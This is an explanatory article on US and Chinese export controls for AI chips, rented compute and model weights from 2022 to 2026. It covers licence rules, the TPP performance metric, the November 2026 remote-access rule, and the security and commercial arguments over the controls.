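# How export controls on AI chips and models affect regional AI development and cyber capacity

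## How exports of AI chips, computing access and models are controlled

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) require companies to get a government's permission before sending certain AI hardware, software or know-how to particular countries or buyers, or for particular uses. The United States runs the most extensive system. It has restricted who may buy the most powerful AI processors since October 2022, and who may rent large numbers of them in data centres abroad since November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, and China is their main target. Supporters of the controls want to prevent a rival from gaining military and hacking power. Chip companies would rather be free to sell their products, and many governments outside the dispute mostly want access to the technology. The US government rewrote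 the rules several times between 2022 and 2026, so what they allow depends on the date.

### Why a few governments can control the supply

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To train one, a computer multiplies large grids of numbers together, checks how far the result is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process. An ordinary processor does relatively few calculations at a time, so it is too slow for this. Today's AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw video games and which has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once. These chips also need very fast memory beside the processor, or the arithmetic units sit idle, and fast links to other chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them working together. Answering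 users' questions with a finished model takes the same sort of hardware. People in the field call this processing power "compute".

Very few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of those sold outside China, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. The fast memory they need comes mainly from two South Korean firms and one American one. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, calls ASML one of the key bottlenecks in chip fabrication, which is why Washington was so pleased to bring the Netherlands into its chip alliance in June 2026. Most of the other machines in a chip plant come from American and Japanese firms. China has its own chip designers, most notably Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC, but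 it cannot buy ASML's best machines. A handful of governments can therefore block most of the supply, and American law lets Washington restrict much of what the other countries export.

### The legal tools

The basic tool is the licence, BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and gives each an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. Transfers after the first sale can also need their own licence. These include sending a chip on from Singapore to China, which counts as a "reexport", and handing it to another firm inside Malaysia, which counts as an "in-country transfer".

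How close a licence requirement comes to a ban depends on the licence review policy, the standard officials apply to applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. BIS can open or close a market by switching between these policies, without changing the list of controlled chips.

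US export controls can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is subject to US controls if its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip plant does. In October 2023 BIS put two Chinese AI chip designers and their subsidiaries on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. As a result, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) needs a BIS licence to send those Chinese firms the chips they designed, according to the law firm note *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A December 2024 rule extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods and tightened controls on chipmaking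 equipment and high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. For example, if a firm in California shows controlled chipmaking technology to an employee who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats that as an export to China. A foreign student who runs a program on a university's AI chips does not receive technology or source code just by doing so.

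An is-informed letter lets BIS act faster and more narrowly than a general rule does. In the letter, BIS tells one company that a certain product, customer or use now needs a licence. BIS sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022, weeks before any public rule existed, which is why the policy began piecemeal. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes weeks of confusion after a partial disclosure on 1 September, until the government published the full policy on 7 October.

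### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needs a number that separates a data-centre chip from a games card. Since 2023 that number has been total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Manufacturers normally advertise a speed that already counts both operations, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

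Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same result. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's score from doubling when someone chooses a coarser number format. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, but these assume a shortcut for data full of zeros, which TPP ignores. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates 790,000,000 TPP with some 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 each, which is a rough check on the H100 figure.

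Total processing performance (TPP) measures only a chip's arithmetic performance, so Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 even though its much faster memory makes it the better chip for many jobs.

### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

BIS later said its rule of 7 October 2022 was meant to restrict China's ability both to purchase and to manufacture advanced computing chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it could both calculate quickly and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia promptly made versions of its chips with slower links that it could legally sell to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for treating link speed as a chokepoint when manufacturers could understate it or sell chips whose link speed the buyer could adjust later, and for underestimating how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

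BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) fixed this a year later by dropping the link-speed test and controlling any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker chips that have high performance for their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The 2023 rule also extended licence requirements to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to stop chips from reaching China through them. It also added a test based on where a buyer has its headquarters. From 17 November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5 in the US regulations) needed a licence for these chips wherever it wanted them delivered. Perkins Coie listed 22 arms-embargoed countries in early 2025, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela.

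In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the entire world, with exceptions. Eighteen allies and partners got the widest exception, according to the law firm King & Spalding, while arms-embargoed countries and Macau got almost none. All other countries were in a middle tier, with a quota that Perkins Coie put at 790,000,000 TPP per country. A government could double its country's quota by making agreements with the United States. The rule also created the first general export control on AI models, under the new classification ECCN 4E091. This control covered the weights of closed models (those that users reach only through a developer's or partner's service) if training them had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations,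 but not open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Because the rule had also moved older requirements around, exporters could not easily tell which parts of the text still applied.

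The next change went the other way. On 15 January 2026 BIS switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. As the Federal Register (2026) printed it, the rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fit under these limits. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. To get the gentler review, the exporter has to certify a good deal:

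- American customers will not wait longer for their own chips as a result, and no foundry capacity will shift away from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what US customers have received.
- The Chinese recipient screens its own customers, so that military users and other forbidden parties cannot log in remotely.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment there.

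The applicant must also submit a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, cloud providers also need BIS's permission to give model weights trained on the chips to any customer not named in the application. The firm also links the rule to a 25% tariff that President Trump proclaimed the same day on such chips passing through the United States to foreign buyers. The more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan must enter the United States, incur the tariff and go through a test programme before it can be shipped to Shanghai. A direct shipment from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. Applications for chips above the limits are also still normally denied, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

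The Diffusion Rule left some exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia, because the requirement was now part of a rule that was not being enforced. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that they did. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the requirement to November 2023 and explains that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule never applied to it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the requirement covers the strongest chips in 3A090, a weaker class of chips, and computers built around either. BIS did not ask legitimate data centres to switch off chips already running.

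The guidance concerned chips that a Chinese-headquartered company acquires. It did not stop the same company from renting them.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Renting access to chips had been lawful because the law controls exports of goods, software and technology, and a customer who logs in to a distant computer receives none of these. BIS took that view in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and again in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not import H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in a third country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS express power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as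 a response to this perceived "cloud loophole". *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending legislation on 4 December 2026.

BIS did not wait for Congress. It published an interim final rule, a kind that takes effect at once and collects public comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. (The text says "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules said AI, because an executive order changed the government's terminology. The chips are the same.)

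**Remote access.** BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still controls the chip itself, but bases the restriction on how the chip will be used. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Officials review applications case by case. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking, and BIS expects sellers, foundries and data centres to look into their customers' ownership.

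Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. An operator cannot stay below this threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, because data centres that share work over a network as a unified whole count as one. An operator that already owns the chips and later starts renting them out above the threshold needs a licence for that change of use. The usual *de minimis* exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not help either, because a controlled chip still counts after someone builds it into a foreign server.

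A large exception covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for an online shop or videos for a social network. These do not need a licence because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat. The exception leaves Chinese retail and social media companies considerable room to keep renting hardware abroad, though the same hardware can also be used for other purposes.

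A data centre that was providing compute above the threshold before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS's leverage comes from operators' need to keep buying chips. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments. The warning is fair, because BIS's own opinions had for years placed remote computing outside the regulations.

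Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule applies regardless of the end customer or the number of chips. BIS cites a high risk of diversion, in which chips licensed for one place end up in another. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can keep receiving chips without a licence, while exports to a Malaysian company require one. The Commerce Secretary can add countries in consultation with the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the US control system.

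**Chips made to order.** A Chinese firm that cannot buy an Nvidia chip might design its own and have a foreign foundry make it. Under older rules, foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip if its designer is outside BIS's approved group. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

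BIS removed most of the 2025 Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the worldwide licence requirement and ECCN 4E091. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and restored the narrower country-based requirements that existed before 2025.

The rule applies to a data centre based on where its customer has its headquarters, so the data centre itself can be anywhere, including Frankfurt. A 90-day period applies to data centres already serving customers the rule covers, and a separate 30-day clause covers chips in transit. Some press reports misdescribe these terms. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that the restrictions apply to data centres "in countries under U.S. arms embargoes" and that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licences.

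### What 12,000,000 TPP means in practice

Divide the threshold by the H100's score:

$$12{,}000{,}000 \div 15{,}800 \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

Suppose a Japanese company runs a data centre near Osaka, and an AI developer from Hangzhou wants to rent H100s there. If the developer rents 700, the total is 700 × 15,800 = 11,060,000 TPP. The remote-access control does not apply, and the Japanese company can buy and rent out the chips much as before, unless another prohibition applies, such as one on military uses. If the developer rents 900, the total is 14,220,000 TPP, and a supplier that knows about the deal needs a licence before it ships the chips. If the chips are already in the data centre and the developer increases its rental from 700 to 900, the Japanese company needs the licence.

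| What the Osaka company rents out | Aggregate TPP | Licence under the remote-access control? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s to the Hangzhou developer | 11,060,000 | No |
| 900 H100s to the same developer | 14,220,000 | Yes |
| 450 at each of two linked sites, same developer | 14,220,000 | Yes, because linked sites count together |
| 900 H100s to a Chinese online shop, only for product recommendations | 14,220,000 | No, under the recommender exception |
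| 900 H100s to a French company with no Chinese parent | 14,220,000 | No |

If the data centre were in Malaysia, the Japanese company would need a licence to bring in the chips in all of these rows, because of the five-country requirement. It is less clear how the rule treats two unrelated Chinese tenants with 450 chips each. BIS's introduction to the rule uses "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, and Morrison Foerster identifies the method of aggregation as a subject for public comments, so a careful operator would not assume that it is below the threshold.

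The threshold stays fixed while chips improve. At 36,000 TPP each, 334 B200s are enough to cross it.

The threshold is also low by the standards of frontier training. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. A cluster of that size would need a little over four years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model, even at its theoretical peak, which no real cluster sustains. A Chinese company renting just under the threshold could not train a model of that size in any useful time, though it could train smaller ones or serve finished models to customers. The control will therefore catch many projects far short of the frontier, which fits BIS's stated aim of limiting compute for running advanced models as well as training them.

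The rules also treat a Chinese company differently depending on where the same chip is located and whether the company owns or rents it. If it wants H200s for its own data centre in Shanghai, case-by-case review is available under the January conditions. If it wants to own them in Osaka, there is a presumption of denial. If it rents more than about 760 of them from someone else in Osaka, the review is again case by case. The rules seem to have been added as separate fixes, with no clear single theory of risk behind them.

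### Controls on the models themselves

Since the removal of ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, the United States has had no general licence requirement for exporting AI model weights. This changes little in practice because BIS never enforced the requirement. Commerce can still apply export controls to a single company, as it did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks. Lawfare analysed that episode in October 2026.

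On 16 October 2026, China proposed a general list of export controls covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Under these rules, a Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model on servers in Jakarta, but a user there could freely use the same model through the developer's website. The United States has just taken a different approach, restricting remote use of chips but not model weights.

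The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and it promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. These provisions matter to foreign users because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The draft already affects exporters, who must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

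## The case for restricting exports

The US rules are a patchwork partly because their supporters have different goals. The supporters agree that Chinese companies should not be free to buy or rent as many advanced AI chips as they can pay for. Some worry mainly about what the Chinese military would do with the chips. Others want the United States to stay ahead in AI generally, and a smaller group wants time to make the technology safe.

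The controls have Republican and Democratic supporters. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the only witness at *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said of the race to control machine intelligence that "Losing this race is not an option". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met one American of either party who believed "we should let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Both senators want to keep the chips out of China, but Scott mostly emphasized competition and Warren military use.

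### The argument, premise by premise

The fullest statement of the security case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper from the American company that develops the Claude models. The case needs five premises:

1. The most capable AI models take enormous amounts of compute.
2. Firms in the United States and a few allied countries control the supply.
3. A buyer who loses access to that supply cannot soon replace it.
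4. The capability the buyer would otherwise gain matters for war and cyber operations.
5. Withholding it is worth the cost to exporters and partner countries.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting exports, since a chip shortage holds back its Chinese competitors. It has also turned away business on the same grounds. Chhabra (2025), testifying for it in the Senate, said that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world with majority owners from China or other restricted regions.

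The case that compute matters starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Anthropic credits most past gains in AI to simply using more compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the obvious counterexample because it came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model in early 2025 without the best Nvidia chips. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that DeepSeek's engineering was impressive but that frontier developers need both efficiency and raw compute. Anthropic adds that finding efficient methods also takes compute, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments.

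James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told The Cipher Brief that pushing the frontier takes more and more compute, but the compute needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling. Suppose a certain hacking skill takes 50,000 chips to train this year and 5,000 in a few years. A rival with 5,000 chips would have to wait until then, and the leader would probably have more advanced capabilities by that time. If Sanders is right, chip limits can delay a rival from gaining a capability but cannot prevent it permanently.

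Supporters also focus on compute because governments can restrict access to it. China has plenty of data, skilled people and manufacturing capacity, and Washington can do little about any of them. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* shows that the supply of AI chips and chipmaking machinery is concentrated. In the last quarter of 2025, American firms accounted for 96% of the world's AI computing capacity: 67% for Nvidia, 18% for Google and 11% for Amazon. These shares are based on who designed the chips, not who made them. The United States (41%), Europe (24%) and Japan (24%) account for 89% of the value of chipmaking machinery.

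China could try to replace imported chips with its own, but Anthropic cites a forecast, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If it doubled in 2027 while Nvidia's quadrupled, the ratio would fall from 4% to 2%. The forecast is therefore good evidence about who will be ahead, but much weaker evidence about whether China will have enough chips for a particular military purpose.

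Supporters think the shortage will last because China is cut off from ASML's best machines and cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Rasser called that timeline "not credible" for leading-edge chips, though perhaps achievable for older components and packaging. Sanders expects China to succeed eventually and asks why America should equip it to compete in the meantime.

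Anthropic disputes the common worry that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. It says Beijing launched its big chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls existed. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who said that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Anthropic thinks most Chinese claims that the controls are futile come from officials and state media trying to influence Washington.

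BIS wrote in the preamble to its November 2026 rule that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and could support cyber-espionage, "targeted cyber-disruption", the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The list covers possible uses and does not record what China has done with rented chips. Anthropic says more specifically that the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support offensive hacking, and that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. DeepSeek trained those models while the controls were in force, so the example is better evidence of the capability's military importance than of the controls' ability to withhold it.

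Anthropic's other example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes much further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he expects AI to become the dominant source of a nation's military and economic power. He imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, another 10 million to drone manufacture, and so on. A country three years behind, he writes, might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. Someone who accepts that comparison will tolerate much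 larger sacrifices to stay ahead than someone who expects AI to matter about as much as earlier military software did.

Supporters of export restrictions say least about their costs. Scott puts national security ahead of profit, but that ranking doesn't show how much security is gained by giving up a sale. Anthropic replies that selling to China could lose American firms customers elsewhere. If Chinese companies can meet their needs at home with American chips, it argues, Huawei can export its own older chips and fill data centres in poorer countries with cheap Chinese hardware and models. BIS says that Washington still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, so the restrictions are meant to be selective.

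### Three aims that call for different controls

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in The Cairo Review, describes how the American debate shifted. In 2021 and 2022 it was mostly about preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI. The focus then moved to slowing China's progress in general. Supporters still use both justifications, often together, and some add a third, buying time. The three aims would lead to rather different rules.

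If the aim is to stop the Chinese armed forces from using American chips, the natural control is to license chips according to who will use them and for what. An official can then approve chips for an online shop and refuse them to a weapons laboratory. The November rule's exception for commercial recommender systems fits this aim well, and so do the January 2026 conditions in the Federal Register that require Chinese buyers to screen their remote customers.

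An army can use AI models without owning the chips that trained them, because a commercial developer can train a model for ordinary business and later give the military a copy. To address this, Rasser proposes banning sales of chips above a set performance level to users in countries of concern, whatever their stated purpose. This is simpler to enforce, but it also blocks many harmless uses and in practice comes close to a control on Chinese AI as a whole.

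Many supporters of export controls want to preserve the American lead in AI. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Anthropic puts the current American lead at several months or more and wants it to be 12 to 24 months by 2028. It thinks that whoever leads will set the rules for the technology, and it fears that AI could let an authoritarian government repress people with fewer human enforcers.

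If the goal is a general lead in AI, China's total compute matters much more than which Chinese company holds it. The controls then have to cover rented chips, smuggled chips and the machines that make chips. Anthropic would add measures against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, because a rival that can copy American models needs fewer chips to keep up. It would also promote American AI exports to other countries.

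Seen this way, the recommender exception looks like a mistake. Suppose a Chinese video company has 5,000 good chips in Shanghai, all used to recommend videos. It rents 5,000 more in Osaka, moves the recommendation software there, and trains a language model on the chips at home. The company has followed the rule and used the Osaka chips as permitted, but it has gained 5,000 chips for AI development. By contrast, the January limit on sales to China, at half of what American customers have received, preserves an American advantage in each product, though it does nothing to keep a particular chip away from the military.

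Lawmakers also combine the two aims. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of four bills that American Action Forum reviews, would codify limits on exports of the most advanced chips. It would also require the government to verify that buyers do not support military or surveillance activities that threaten American interests.

Another argument for export controls is that a lead gives developers time to make their models safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. Developers would use the time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He argued that chip controls help because developers with a rival close behind feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. In 2025, he had told ChinaTalk that supporting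 the controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed".

Export controls alone cannot gain time for safety. Even if they work perfectly, American developers could use a two-year lead to go faster still, so someone also has to slow the leaders down. Amodei (2026) accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes legal limits on how fast American companies may let AI improve itself, and wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He still opposes a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

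A head start of even a few months could matter a lot if it goes to people who repair software. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. The useful control here is over who gets a new model and when. Chip limits help only by making it less likely that an attacker trains an equivalent model in the meantime.

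Rasser also says that the controls buy time, but he mostly means years for America and its allies to extend their lead, strengthen their supply chains and shape how the world governs AI. His aim is closer to Moolenaar's than to Amodei's, and the phrase is popular partly because people with either aim can use it.

### Whether the controls need allies

Almost everyone who supports the controls would like other governments to join in. They disagree about how much the controls can achieve without them.

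Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China unless the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking machines cooperate, above all Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Their firms sell a lot to China, so the costs of controls fall unevenly. Washington persuaded Japan to restrict some equipment exports in 2023, but some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo feared that Beijing would retaliate and that Japanese firms would lose important customers. Park also thinks reported quarrels inside the Trump administration over selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China have made the American commitment less credible. It is hard to ask Japanese companies to give up Chinese customers when Nvidia may keep its own. Park wants the United States to admit the costs to allies and help offset them.

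History gives some support to this view. American Action Forum notes that US controls have usually been stricter than European and Asian ones, letting foreign suppliers take the business that American firms gave up. Even when the Western allies coordinated their controls during the Cold War, through a committee known as CoCom, they delayed their adversaries' acquisition of technology but did not prevent it.

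Sanders is more confident about what Washington can do by itself. He thinks it could reduce chip smuggling to negligible levels, if it had the political will, by using technology that verifies a chip's location. Nvidia has reportedly built such a feature, and an American law could require it. But Sanders says the most important step is to strengthen and enforce the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, where the United States has less of the market. According to the American Action Forum, Europe and Japan together produce 48% of the equipment by value, compared with 41% for the United States.

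The foreign direct product rule already gives Washington a legal claim over much of that foreign equipment, and the proposed MATCH Act would extend American authority over foreign-made products while encouraging allies to adopt similar rules. Amodei supports the bill and imagines a coalition of democracies that share chips and machinery freely, deny them to adversaries, and attract other countries to join. BIS relies more on threats, both against governments that tolerate evasion and against the foreign companies involved. Under its November rule, it may put those companies on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

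How much Washington needs foreign companies' help depends on its aim. It could probably delay China by a year or two mostly through controls on chips, since American companies design nearly all of the best ones. A lead that lasts into the 2030s would require keeping China from making comparable chips in quantity, and for that Washington needs the Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment and the South Korean memory firms.

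## The case for selling American AI abroad

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "America must win the global AI competition". Tim Scott had said something similar when he opened the hearing, but the two disagree about how to win. Huang thinks a country leads in a technology when other countries build on it, so refusing a sale can hurt the United States as well as its rival.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) sets out three principles. The first is that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. The second is that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The third is that open models matter to American innovation, partly because researchers can examine them and make them safer. He adds that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to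 comply, though senators doubt that Nvidia has always complied.

Huang's principle of America first concedes that American buyers should be served before foreign ones, and the January 2026 conditions on sales to China follow the same idea. In his statement, he doesn't name any chip he would sell to China. But he has argued before that sales there would help keep the country dependent on American technology, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

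### From a sale to a lasting lead

The argument starts with the cost of designing a new chip, which is about the same whether the company sells one million or ten million. Suppose a design costs $10 billion and each chip earns $10,000. The company has to sell a million to recover its money. If buyers at home and in allied countries want only 800,000, it will drop the project or design something less ambitious, but another 400,000 orders from elsewhere would make the original design profitable. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a spring 2025 paper from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that the American market alone is too small to support globally competitive high-tech firms. Nvidia had just reported a $5.5 billion hit from new limits on the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

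Nvidia is far above the break-even point in that example. It earns much more than it spends on research, so a lost sale mostly costs its shareholders. The argument also assumes that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. If the factories are full, selling a chip to a Chinese customer means one fewer for an American customer, and revenue hardly changes. Lost sales would do more harm to a smaller chip designer, or to Nvidia itself if the present boom ended.

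Software is the stronger part of the case. Many AI programs depend on CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools for its own chips. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite the code that relies on CUDA, tune it for speed again and find the new bugs. Many customers will pay extra for an Nvidia chip to avoid this work. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, reports that Huang and David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wanted to sell China less advanced chips to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang often says that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China. If they all learn Huawei's tools, the software they write will probably run best on Huawei's chips, and foreigners who use that software will have a reason to buy the chips too. This matters more because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

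Lock-in works badly when the customer has noticed it. Beijing disliked the talk of addiction, and Triolo thinks it probably told Chinese firms not to buy the H20. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the more influential parts of Beijing want to wean the country off Nvidia altogether (quoted in Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). If Beijing is that determined, it may pay the switching costs itself, and American sales would then slow the move away from Nvidia but not prevent it.

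A ban, on the other hand, forces Chinese customers to buy from Chinese designers even if the chips are worse, which gives those designers steady revenue and fault reports from many engineers. ITIF cites Huawei as proof. In 2019 TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in Taiwan. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it had a slightly better version, the 910B.

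The Huawei example doesn't quite fit the argument. Those restrictions cut Huawei off from its manufacturer, while Chinese customers could still buy Nvidia's best chips until late 2022. Huawei's recovery is evidence that a determined firm can replace a lost supplier, but it is little evidence of how much a firm gains when its foreign competitors have to leave the market.

ITIF feared that the AI Diffusion Rule's caps on chip exports to some 120 countries, including India, Israel and Singapore, would send buyers to Chinese suppliers. It feared that sudden rule changes would do the same by making American firms look unreliable. It cited analysts who expected Huawei's next chip to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70% of the cost.

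Anthropic predicts the opposite, that selling American chips to China would free Huawei's own chips for export. Which prediction is right depends on whether Huawei can make more chips than it can sell. If it can, Nvidia's return to China would take away customers and income. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, it would lose little income, and the chips that Chinese buyers no longer needed could go to buyers in Jakarta or Riyadh.

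### How a narrow control grows

Paul Triolo, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis and a partner at a business advisory firm, objects mainly to the scope of the controls. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies critical to security. But Sullivan also wanted as large a lead as possible in chips, AI, biotechnology and green technology. Triolo argues that this aim made the yard enormous because it drew in whole supply chains.

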